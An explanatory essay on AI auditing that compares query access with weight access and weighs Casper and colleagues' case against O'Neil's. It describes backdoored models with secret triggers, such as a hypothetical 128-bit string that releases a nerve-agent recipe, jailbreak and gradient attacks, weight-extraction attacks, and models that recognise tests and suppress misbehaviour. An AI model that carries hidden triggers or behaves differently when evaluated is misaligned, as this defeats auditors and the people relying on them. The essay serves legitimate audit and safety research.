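# Query access versus weight access in AI audits: what each can establish

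## Audits, models and kinds of access

An AI audit is a structured check, by someone other than the developer's own team, of whether a model meets a stated requirement, which may concern discrimination, security, or the refusal of dangerous requests. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to the models they test, but it does not specify what that means in practice (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that sending inputs and reading outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit, while others reply that only the outputs matter.

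### A function and its descriptions

A trained model is a function that maps each input to an output. It is also a file of numbers, called weights, which together with the architecture (the plan of arithmetic operations) describe how to compute that function. In a language model, the input is a text, called the prompt, and the weights are used to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A program picks one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to different replies, so strictly speaking the function maps prompts to probability distributions over replies. Treating the random draws as part of the input gives a function with one reply per input.

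The weights determine the function, but the function does not determine the weights. A toy network with a single input x and two hidden neurons is enough to see why:

f(x) = 3·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x + 4)

Each "max" term is a neuron that passes on a positive value and replaces a negative one with zero. Listing the two neurons in the opposite order changes the file but not the function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) use this swap as their first example in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Rescaling a neuron's weights can do the same, since 1.5·max(0, 2x − 2) equals 3·max(0, x − 1) for every x. A layer of 1,000 neurons allows 1,000! orderings, a number with more than 2,500 digits. The attention layers of language models allow still more changes, because they use two of their weight matrices only through a product. One can multiply the first by any invertible matrix and undo the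 change in the second without changing any output.

Two such files give identical answers to every query, but an auditor who opens them finds different numbers and, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains, different activations, the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to its output. However, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) cites theorems that give conditions under which a network's function determines its weights, up to symmetries of this sort. Not every network meets these conditions. For example, adding the terms 5·max(0, x) and −5·max(0, x) to the toy network leaves its output unchanged, because they cancel for every input, so the file now holds two neurons that queries cannot detect.

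### Kinds of access

Casper and colleagues classify auditors by what they can access. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful for showing the differences because its developers released nearly everything: weights, intermediate checkpoints, training data, code, training logs and a public demo (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Suppose an auditor has to check whether the 32-billion-parameter Think version refuses requests for help making a chemical weapon.

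Black-box access means the auditor designs inputs, queries the system and analyses the outputs. The demo page gives roughly this kind of access. The auditor can run a test set of a few thousand such requests and count the refusals. They can write jailbreaks (prompts that get round a refusal) by hand, or have a program vary the wording and keep whatever comes closest to working. They can also develop an attack on another model whose weights they have, then try it on Olmo.

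Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as input embeddings (the numbers into which the model converts the prompt), some activations, or the sampling probabilities. An auditor who can see the probabilities might find that Olmo has a 98% chance of starting its reply with a refusal. From text alone, they would have to send the same prompt many times to learn that. An automated attack can also use the probabilities to keep each change of wording that makes refusal slightly less likely. Grey-box access can show more or less of the model. For their experiment on language models in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) order the levels of access from the reply text to word probabilities to the hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.

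White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. Anyone who downloads Olmo 3 has it. A gradient measures how much a small change in some quantity inside the model would change the output. An auditor can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt will weaken the refusal, instead of guessing as they would with black-box access. They can also attack the activations directly, without searching for a prompt. They can train a small classifier on the activations to test whether Olmo internally distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. They can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small number of new examples, to test whether it still has knowledge of chemical weapons that it refuses to share.

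De facto white-box access is Casper and colleagues' term for a very light shade of grey-box access, in which auditors can run any white-box procedure indirectly but cannot copy the weights. Auditors would have had this kind of access to Olmo if the Allen Institute had kept the weights on its own servers and run the auditors' gradient attacks and fine-tuning jobs on request. For auditing, it comes close to full white-box access, and the restriction is there to prevent leaks.

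Outside-the-box access covers information about how a model was developed and deployed, such as its methodology, source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's internal test results. With this access, the auditor could search Olmo's pretraining data, about 6 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), for texts on making nerve agents, or read the later training sets to see which refusals the developers tried to teach. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, outside-the-box access supplements the other kinds rather than ranking above them, because an auditor who has only this access cannot query the model, even to run a test set.

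Other authors define these categories differently, and they disagree most about fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access and reserve white-box for fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers incident investigation, uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a deployed system's logs and system prompts but no access to the model's internals. The label "grey-box audit" therefore tells readers little unless the report lists what the auditors could access. Under any of these definitions, outside evaluators of commercial models often get only black-box access.

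### Average and worst-case properties

A behavioural property depends only on which outputs the model gives to which inputs, so two model files that compute the same function share all their behavioural properties. "Refuses requests for chemical weapons" is a behavioural property, but "contains no neurons that cancel out" and "was trained without medical records" are not.

"Refuses at least 99% of such requests" is an average property. It has a definite meaning only once somebody names the probability distribution D from which the requests come:

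Pr[f(x) is a refusal] ≥ 0.99, for x drawn from D

A model may pass easily when D consists of blunt requests in plain English but fail when D consists of requests disguised as chemistry homework. Goyal and colleagues measure another average property, the fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's mean predictions for two groups of people, so no single query can reveal it.

"Never gives this output" is a worst-case property. If y is a working recipe for a nerve agent, the requirement is that f(x) ≠ y for every possible input x. This doesn't depend on how inputs are distributed, so a single bad input violates it, however unlikely anyone is to type that input. A model that gives out the recipe once in a million requests easily passes the 99% test, but over a billion requests it gives out the recipe about a thousand times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language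 Model Behaviors*, describe how a model can seem safe in a small trial, then give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. When replies are sampled randomly, a strict "never" must cover the random draws as well as the prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports many cases in which a nominally safe model had only a small probability of a harmful reply, yet one large enough for such replies to occur at the scale of deployment.

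### A model with a secret trigger

Rare failures can be accidental or deliberate. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank confirms that the model is accurate on held-out customer records, but this test will miss odd behaviour on inputs that are rare among its customers. A dishonest firm can exploit this by building the model so that a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval, and then selling the trick to applicants.

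Such a modification is a backdoor, and the input or feature that sets it off is the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, put the idea in mathematical form for models that answer only 0 or 1. Take an original function f, a distribution D of inputs and a trigger x\*. A backdoored function f\* satisfies two conditions:

Pr[f\*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D, but f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*)

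The number ε is small, so the two functions agree almost everywhere and differ at the trigger.

The same can be done with a language model. Let f be a clean model that never writes out the nerve-agent recipe. Someone who controls the training tosses a coin 128 times and records the results as a 128-bit string s, which is 32 characters long in hexadecimal. They then produce a model f\* that replies with the recipe if the prompt contains s and otherwise replies exactly as f does. There are 2¹²⁸ possible strings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and only the person who tossed the coin knows which one triggers the recipe.

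Users who do not know s will practically never type it, so f\* has the same refusal rate as f on ordinary requests and passes the 99% test if f does. But it fails "never gives this output", and anyone who learns s can get the recipe at will. The example is idealised in that only the exact string works. A backdoor trained into a real network might also respond to strings that resemble s, which would give an auditor something to find.

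### Efficient computation and two kinds of limit

Trying all the strings would expose the backdoor, but nobody can do it. Computer scientists distinguish slow computations from infeasible ones by how the number of steps grows with the size n of the problem. An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Searching all strings of n bits takes up to 2ⁿ steps. For n = 128, n² is 16,384, whereas 2ⁿ is the 39-digit number above. Adding a single bit to the secret doubles 2ⁿ, while n² only quadruples when the secret's length doubles.

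The definition concerns how an algorithm's running time grows, not how fast it runs on a particular machine. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, even though it is useless in practice. The definition is still the standard dividing line, and it rests on the idea that a problem's difficulty does not depend on the hardware. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* credits Alan Cobham with making that argument in 1965. Proving that a problem has no efficient solution is hard. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, even the most famous conjecture of this kind, that P is smaller than NP (roughly, that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve), is still open. Theorems about what auditors cannot feasibly do therefore tend to rest on cryptographic assumptions that most experts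 believe but nobody has proved.

An auditor can fail because they have too little data or too little computing power. Suppose an auditor has sent f\* a million prompts, none of which contained s. The clean model f would have given the same replies, so the auditor cannot tell from the record which model produced it, however much computing power they have. This is an information-theoretic limit, and only more data can lift it.

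Suppose instead that the auditor holds the weights of f\*. The weights determine the model's reply to every prompt, including those that contain s, so they give the auditor enough information to settle the question. With unlimited time, the auditor could run the model on all 2¹²⁸ strings to find the answer. At a billion billion runs per second, that would take about ten trillion years. Unless the weights allow a faster method, the auditor faces a computational limit and cannot extract the answer in practice.

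Formal work on backdoors treats access and computing power as separate variables. Goldwasser and colleagues limit both of their hypothetical auditors to polynomial time and vary only their access. One can query the model, while the other receives its complete description. Christiano and colleagues always provide the complete description and vary the computing power from unlimited to polynomial time.

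Which properties of a model can an auditor establish by sending inputs and reading outputs, and how many queries does each require? When queries are not enough, does having the weights make it feasible to compute the answer?

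## The claim against black-box audits and the reply that only behaviour matters

Casper and colleagues answer that queries establish too little, and that an auditor with the weights can establish much more. They were arguing against a view that had already reached lawmakers. In 2021 Google, lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. The opposing case runs through several sections of Casper and colleagues' paper. Reduced to premises and a conclusion, it looks like this:

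The first premise is that a model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter.

Premise 2: A finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system unless the auditor makes further assumptions.

Premise 3: Auditors who can use gradients, activations and fine-tuning find failures that queries would miss, or would take much longer to find.

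Premise 4: A rigorous audit has to look for failures of that kind.

Conclusion: A rigorous audit needs more than queries.

Casper and colleagues leave the last premise largely implicit, but the conclusion does not follow without it. An auditor who only has to measure last year's error rate can accept the other three premises and still need only inputs and outputs.

The premise about finite queries depends heavily on its clause about assumptions. If the auditor assumes that test requests come from the same distribution D as real ones, a random sample gives an estimate of the refusal rate with a known margin of error, which is a statistical guarantee. No such convenient assumption is available for the claim that a model "never gives this output". The premise also leaves open whether access to the weights would give a better guarantee, so the argument depends mostly on the premise about tools.

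Casper and colleagues describe how gradient-based searches produce prompts that look like gibberish to people and that human testers would be unlikely to find. They also note that some failures are easier to trigger by altering a model's activations than by searching for an input text. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both leading models at the time, were white-box attacks that researchers developed on an open model and then transferred. This example supports the use of white-box methods, but it weakens the case for giving auditors the weights of the model they are auditing, since the attackers did not need the weights of GPT-4 or Claude 2. Casper and colleagues also grant that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that thorough analysis of large networks remains an open challenge.

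The paper concludes that white-box and outside-the-box access allow "substantially more scrutiny" than black-box access alone, which is a milder claim than its title. The milder claim is hard to dispute, because an auditor with the weights can run every query that a black-box auditor can, as well as other tests. Queries could still be enough for many audits. However, the closing section calls the deeper kinds of access "necessary but not sufficient for rigor", so the paper makes the strong claim in its text as well as its title. Its survey of tools supports the milder claim much better. To prove that the weights are necessary, it would have to show that no audit without them could be rigorous, whatever the requirement, and one convincing counterexample would refute that.

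### Five limitations, five replies and two cases

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, thinks her own work is such a counterexample. In *Dealing with High Impact AI* (2023), she lists regulators, enforcement agencies and private companies among her clients, in industries such as insurance, housing and credit. In February 2024 she replied to Casper and colleagues in *Black box auditing is fine*, a post on her blog, mathbabe. They list five limitations of black-box access, and she calls all five wrong, although she accepts three as fact and denies only that they are flaws.

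Two cases help test the replies. In one, a company's screening tool scored 40,000 job applicants last year, and the auditor has every application and score, along with each applicant's sex and race. In the other, a developer is about to release a general-purpose language model that has no users yet.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits have limited coverage because auditors must rely on heuristics to pick relevant inputs, and so miss jailbreaks, backdoors and other failures that typical test sets do not contain. O'Neil replies that she uses all the historical data she can get instead of inventing inputs, and that this data shows how the system treated actual people. This is a good answer for the screening tool. ORCAA's method, set out in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, compares men's and women's average scores while controlling for legitimate factors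 such as experience and education. The auditor can do this for all 40,000 applicants without choosing any inputs. However, this isn't black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, because the auditor sends no queries and depends on someone providing the records.

Real records are often worse than these. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) examines New York's rules for auditing hiring tools. The rules call for historical data and allow test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. They also forbid auditors to infer an applicant's missing race or sex, so an employer that never asked for this information may have a huge archive and still need invented applicants. *Access Denied* (2025) describes getting enough high-quality data as an important challenge for auditors generally. The unreleased language model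 has no historical data, so somebody has to make up the prompts, and the objection about heuristics applies in full.

O'Neil agrees that black-box access prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately. But she thinks auditors only have to determine whether something is going wrong, and whoever fixes it can find out where. Her example is the health-care company Optum: if its algorithm treats black patients badly, the audit only needs to show that. Similarly, the screening tool might sort applicants by job, score them with several models and apply a cut-off, but if equally qualified women score lower, that is a finding whichever part caused it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats the investigation of incidents as a separate task, which fits her distinction between detecting a problem and locating its cause.

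To know what an audit of a language model product covers, the auditor needs to know which part of the product does the refusing. Suppose the product refuses to give out a nerve-agent recipe only because a separate filter blocks the model's reply. The product passes the test, but the result does not carry over if the developer also sells the model without the filter, or if a thief copies the weights. The auditor doesn't need the weights to find this out, since queries to the unfiltered model would be enough.

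The two sides disagree most directly about systems that pass tests for bad reasons. Casper and colleagues warn that a system may satisfy simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its reasoning is biased. O'Neil says that an auditor doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes, preferably on many tests. The screening tool might, for example, mark applicants down for career breaks and up for a certain hobby, both more common among women, so that the two effects cancel out on average. The average gap between men and women would be zero for last year's applicants, but a gap would open if next year's applicants had different hobbies. In a comment under the mathbabe post, O'Neil says that every system needs constant monitoring because things change in weird ways. Monitoring would catch the new gap, but only after some applicants had lost out.

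*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) later makes the same point in defence of white-box audits. It argues that auditors can easily vary a concrete criterion such as a PhD in their test applications, but not an abstract one such as gender, which a model may infer from many correlated details. This is a stronger objection to invented applications than to O'Neil's real ones, which already contain those details.

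Consistent passing is also poor evidence if the company can tamper with what the auditor sees. In *Fade to grey*, Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) cite research showing that a platform can hand over a doctored sample of its data that passes a fairness test and that the auditor cannot tell from an honest sample. A complete set of records would prevent this if somebody could verify that it was complete. A company could also doctor the answers to queries. Goyal and colleagues simulated developers who reported a small classifier's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Detectors that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at catching this, however many queries they had. Access to hidden layers helped with detection, but extra access made little difference to measuring a fairness gap.

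A language model may pass an audit because it recognises that it is being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that if capable models can recognise tests and suppress their misbehaviour, a lack of observed failures is no longer strong evidence of robustness, but that black-box red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) is still indispensable. An article by O'Neil's firm also acknowledges the problem, and mentions a Claude 3 model that suggested during a 2024 evaluation that an out-of-place sentence might be there to test its attention. A backdoored model, such as the one with the 128-bit trigger, can pass consistently without recognising tests.

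O'Neil and her opponents agree that black-box methods are unreliable for explaining decisions. Casper and colleagues note that these methods often fail to identify which features of an input caused a decision, and that language models' accounts of their own decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. O'Neil proposes testing whether an algorithm causes meaningful harm instead of asking how it thinks. New York's audits of hiring tools don't need explanations, because the rules require selection rates, scores and ratios between groups. But Casper and colleagues point out that people harmed by an automated decision in the European Union may have a right to an explanation. If an audit has to check whether rejected applicants get a truthful explanation, following O'Neil's advice would leave that unchecked.

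For the language model, Casper and colleagues want to look inside to predict behaviour. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. Suppose an auditor trains a classifier on the model's activations, and the classifier cannot detect whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. This would be stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics than any set of sample conversations could provide. But a model that can repeat what the user said about their politics must have that information somewhere in its activations. A good classifier will therefore usually find it, and the auditor still has to work out whether it affects the answers.

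O'Neil's position is most straightforward on repair. She says that people who want to fix problems should not call themselves auditors, and that combining the jobs would create a conflict of interest, with an incentive to find problems or to find only fixable ones. An auditor of the screening tool can report the gap and leave, but an auditor of the language model may have to come back to judge whether a repair worked, even though someone else designed it. Developers can train a model on the prompts that made it fail, and Casper and colleagues warn that this may leave the underlying problem in place. Rerunning the old prompts would then show an improvement that might not hold for new wordings.

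### Whether harm is occurring and whether it can be ruled out

Most of this disagreement comes from two different audit questions. O'Neil asks whether harm is occurring. Given a record of n decisions,

R = {(x₁, f(x₁)), …, (xₙ, f(xₙ))}

she calculates how the system treated each group and compares the result with a threshold. Casper and colleagues want to know whether harm can be ruled out, a worst-case question that also covers inputs found in no record. They write that black-box methods can only show that failures exist, by finding inputs that cause them. This is a serious limitation if the auditor has to rule out harm. It is no limitation at all if the auditor has to report harm that has happened.

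Cen and Alur's comparison of audits with hypothesis tests helps explain why neither side convinces the other. A null hypothesis stands until the evidence overturns it, so, like a legal presumption, it puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it. If the law presumes that a hiring tool is fair, an auditor needs evidence of harm, which records can supply. But if a regulator presumes that a new model is dangerous, somebody needs evidence that harm will not occur, which is much harder to get from outputs. The choice of presumption is a policy decision that experiments on access cannot settle.

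What counts as "rigorous" therefore depends on the stated requirement. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing evidence against a specified claim, for instance that an image classifier stays accurate when a given kind of noise is added. An auditor can test that claim by adding the noise, without access to the weights. Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit but not always enough. They consider it the minimum because the same training data or procedure can produce very different models, and queries test the one in use. Auditors sometimes need more, they argue, because queries cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

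Disagreement remains about general-purpose language models, which O'Neil does not exempt. In SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On (with Dr. Cathy O'Neil)*, she ranks chatbots that tell children to kill themselves among the most terrifying algorithms. ORCAA advises auditing language models one use at a time, starting where the stakes are highest. Its example is Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association took offline in 2023 after it gave users harmful diet advice. Auditors who had asked people with eating disorders what they feared would have known which questions to try, and ORCAA argues that such an audit could have prevented the failure. But this means testing with invented inputs, so O'Neil's claim to avoid heuristics holds only where there are records. ORCAA also concedes that red teaming cannot find risks nobody has imagined, and recommends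 continuous monitoring too. Monitoring is reasonable when an early failure can be corrected, but it is much less reassuring when the failure is a working recipe for a nerve agent, which nobody can recall once it is released.

Casper and colleagues say that such a model needs more than tests of expected uses, and suggest that access to the weights meets that need. The first claim is better supported than the second. *AI Integrity* (2026) also calls black-box evaluation inadequate for backdoors, but it describes "significant challenges" for white-box methods too, since leading models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Le Merrer and Tredan object that white-box methods have to be tailored to each model, while a black-box test works on all of them, and that auditors facing an outside company usually have to use black-box tests anyway. They would give auditors some extra information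 about the model, but only as much as the audit needs, along with legal powers to check that it is true.

Both camps worry about false reassurance. Casper and colleagues warn that poor audits can increase unjustified trust, and Frazier and O'Neil (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how auditing can create a false sense of security. When auditors report that they found no harm, readers can easily think they ruled it out, and an auditor with the weights can write such a misleading report as easily as one without them.

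### Four versions of the claim

"Black-box access is insufficient" can mean at least four things, and refuting one of them leaves the others standing.

The claim against black-box audits can be about identifiability, meaning that even knowing the model's answer to every possible input would not settle the auditor's question. Casper and colleagues come close to this when they worry about biased reasoning behind fair outputs. O'Neil replies that auditors should not be asking such questions.

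The claim against black-box audits can mean that the outputs would settle the question, but that the auditor would need to make more queries than anyone can. The premise about the vast number of inputs and the example of the model with the 128-bit trigger both concern this version of the claim. The number of queries needed depends on how rare the failure is and on whether the requirement concerns an average or a worst case.

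Neither of these claims implies that having the weights would help. That conclusion requires a further claim about computation, that someone with the weights can work out the answer in a feasible time and someone limited to queries cannot. Casper and colleagues make such a claim when they describe many black-box attacks as "indirect or inefficient versions" of white-box ones. The claim could be true for finding jailbreaks but false for finding a well-hidden backdoor.

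Finally, the claim can mean that, with today's tools and a realistic budget, auditors who have the weights find more faults than equally skilled auditors who don't. Most of the evidence in Casper and colleagues' survey is for this version, and "substantially more scrutiny" is a fair summary of it. Theorems about the hardest cases cannot refute this version, because having the weights may still help a great deal with ordinary faults. Only experiments can test it, and the results may change as tools improve.

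## What a complete record of outputs would settle

An auditor who holds a model's weights has at least as much information as one who can only query it. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) gives an exact way to make such comparisons. It treats an experiment as a set of probability distributions over observations, one for each possible state of the world. In an audit, the unknown state is the model file, and the observation is either a transcript of queries and replies or the file itself. One experiment is at least as informative as another if, for every decision and every way of scoring mistakes, someone using the first can achieve any average result they could achieve with the second.

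QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture, has a numerical example that could also describe a safety test. Suppose the test rates a safe model "good", "unclear" or "bad" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an unsafe model with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Someone then tosses a coin to change each "unclear" to "good" or "bad". A safe model now gets "good" with probability 0.75 and an unsafe one with probability 0.25. A reader who started with even odds would be 86% sure that the model is safe after a "good" from the original test, but only 75% sure after a "good" from the altered one. Anyone with the original results can produce the altered ones, but nobody can recover the original results from the altered ones alone. Statisticians call the altered test a garbling of the original.

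Blackwell proved that an experiment is always at least as informative as any garbling of it, meaning any result that can be generated from its outcome without further information about what is being tested. He first proved the converse for two possible states, Sherman and Stein extended it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction. Audits need only the first result. A transcript is a garbling of the weights, because an auditor who has the weights can run the prompts through the model, sample the replies, and discard the weights. Any test designed for query access therefore also works with weight access, with the same error rates.

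This assumes that the auditor can reproduce the whole system. Cen and Alur credit black-box audits with results that are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. An auditor who has the weights but not the product's filters, hidden instructions or sampling settings cannot simulate the product's replies, so the ordering no longer applies. Many other pairs of experiments have no ranking either. For example, an auditor cannot derive a model's training data from a transcript of its replies, or the replies from the training data alone.

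Blackwell's ordering also assumes that observers make the best possible use of what they see, however long the calculation takes, so it cannot show that the weights are useful to an auditor with limited computing power.

### The complete table

The weights contain information that the outputs lack, but an auditor of behaviour may not need it. Write f_θ for the function that the file θ computes. A property P is identifiable from outputs if files that compute the same function always agree on it:

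if f_θ = f_θ′, then P(θ) = P(θ′)

Behavioural properties depend only on a system's outputs, so a complete table with the output for every possible input settles all of them, including whether the system ever gives a particular output. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* about circuits that turn n bits into one. An algorithm with only query access can read the whole table of 2ⁿ entries, build a trivial circuit from it, and run any white-box method on that circuit. This may take far too long, but the table contains all the information about the circuit's behaviour.

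So for any model with finitely many inputs and fixed outputs, enough queries do eventually reveal everything. For some models, trying every input is practical. A credit-scoring rule based on 20 yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 possible inputs, which an auditor could try in under three hours at 100 queries per second.

Language models are different. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of prompts exactly 100 tokens long is

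100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰

An auditor who had sent a billion queries per second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ prompts, far fewer than the number of possible long prompts. Even short prompts soon become too numerous to test exhaustively. At a million queries per second, trying every two-token prompt would take under three hours, but trying every three-token prompt would take 32 years, and every four-token prompt more than three million years.

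When the model samples its replies, the table has to record probabilities, so the auditor has to run each prompt more than once. Estimating the chance of a refusal to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, can take about 9,600 queries per prompt. An auditor with grey-box access can instead calculate the chance of a particular reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

No finite number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. The usual formula for next-token probabilities never gives exactly zero, so every possible reply has some chance of appearing unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens. Almost any language model therefore violates a requirement that it never produce a particular reply. A usable requirement has to set a threshold, such as a chance below one in a billion for every prompt.

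### Whether a limit on model size helps

A model file has a fixed size, so it can encode only finitely many functions, far fewer than there are ways to fill in a table with 10⁵⁰⁰ rows. An auditor might hope to identify the model's function from a small part of the table. A standard bound from learning theory gives a number of random examples that is enough to approximate that function.

Let H be the set of all files that the model could be, and suppose the auditor draws m inputs at random from a distribution D and records the outputs, with any random draws fixed. Take a file in H that disagrees with the true model on more than a fraction ε of D. The probability that it still matches all m recorded outputs is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The probability that any such file in H matches them all is at most |H| times as large. To keep this below δ, it is enough to take

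m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With probability at least 1 − δ, every file that fits the record then agrees with the model on at least a fraction 1 − ε of D.

For 10⁹ parameters of 16 bits each, there are 2^(1.6 × 10¹⁰) possible files, so ln|H| is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 1.1 × 10¹³ examples, far fewer than 10⁵⁰⁰. δ hardly affects the bound, since δ = 0.01 adds only 4.6 to the numerator. Even at a million queries per second, collecting the examples would take about four months.

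That many examples is enough, but an auditor may need far fewer. The bound allows for every possible set of numbers in the file, including sets that no training run would produce, and it assumes random inputs rather than well-chosen ones. The auditor would still have to find a file that fits the record, and the bound does not cover how long that would take.

A copy of this quality would be very useful for measuring average properties. The auditor could use it to calculate any error rate or refusal rate under D to within 0.1 percentage points. But if they want only one such rate, they can estimate it from a few thousand queries without the copy.

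For worst-case properties, the fraction ε is the problem. If D gives equal weight to all 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts, the copy may be wrong on 10⁴⁹⁷ of them. Reducing ε to the weight of a single prompt raises the bound to about 10⁵¹⁰ examples, ten billion times the number of rows in the complete table. Limiting the size of the file does not help because a model with a rare exception, such as a reaction to a secret 128-bit string, can be almost as small as one without it.

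### Recovering the weights from queries

The strongest evidence for the reply comes from cryptographers who recover a network's weights through carefully chosen queries. The toy network f(x) = 3·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x + 4) illustrates the method. Its graph is made of straight pieces, with slope 0 below −4, slope 2 between −4 and 1, and slope 5 above 1. An auditor can measure the slope at a point with two nearby queries. If the slopes at two points differ, the graph bends somewhere between them, and the auditor can find the bend by repeatedly halving the interval.

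The bends at −4 and 1 locate the two neurons, and the changes in slope, 2 and 3, give their weights. The auditor still has to find out on which side of its bend each neuron is active, because 3·max(0, 1 − x) also changes slope by 3 at x = 1. Both must be active to the right of their bends, because the slope on the far left is 0 and a neuron active there would make it negative. If the auditor knows that there are two neurons and nothing else, a few dozen queries determine the output for every x, including values they never tried.

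Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended this to several layers. They looked for bends along random lines, calculated the first layer's weights from the changes of slope in different directions, then stripped off that layer and repeated the process on the next. They extracted a network with about 100,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, in under an hour with about 3 million (2^21.5) queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵ (about 0.00000003) on any input in the permitted range. For a file of that size with 64-bit weights, the learning bound with ε = 0.001 gives 4.5 billion random examples, about 1,500 times the number of queries they used, for a much weaker guarantee.

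The guarantee depends on assumptions, consistent with Casper and colleagues' premise that finite queries guarantee nothing without them. It assumes that the attackers know the number and size of the layers, can send any real-valued input, and can see the network's raw numerical output, computed with 64-bit precision. It also assumes that the network has a single output and that all its neurons are ReLUs, the max(0, ·) units of the toy example. Carlini and colleagues considered only the ReLU assumption fundamental.

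Their attack also needed few queries but a great deal of computation. The time needed to determine which way the neurons face generally grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and a layer of 256 has 2²⁵⁶ combinations. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a polynomial-time method and applied it to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. The new step took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

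More recent attacks have relaxed other assumptions. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extracts networks whose neurons shrink negative values instead of replacing them with zero. Extracting its digit classifiers, which had 31,481 to 39,351 parameters, took 2.4 to 4.1 million queries. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know the number or size of the layers. The attacker guesses a layer's width, starting from one neuron, and runs part of the attack for each guess. If the guess is too large, the weights recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each surplus neuron.

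Shen and colleagues recovered the architecture and weights of every network they tested, although for three small networks one version of the attack used the true orientations of the neurons instead of recovering them. The largest network in their main results has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and about 55,000 parameters. The faster version of the attack took 8.4 million queries and 44 minutes. The method still needs raw outputs and works only on fully connected ReLU networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

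All these methods find a neuron by making it switch on or off. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) studies neurons that do not switch, in a harder setting where the attacker sees only the model's top category, such as "dog" or "car". It found that some neurons in trained networks stayed on or off under many queries, and that some in deeper layers needed exponentially many queries to switch.

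A neuron that is off for every possible input doesn't matter to a behavioural audit, because its incoming weights never affect the output. Leaving out a neuron that is always on causes errors, since it affects the output, and these errors can stop the attack from continuing to later layers. Ito and colleagues therefore work out its effect from neurons in the next layer. Their copy matches the original as long as the first kind of neuron stays off and the second kind stays on, which holds for all but an exponentially small share of inputs.

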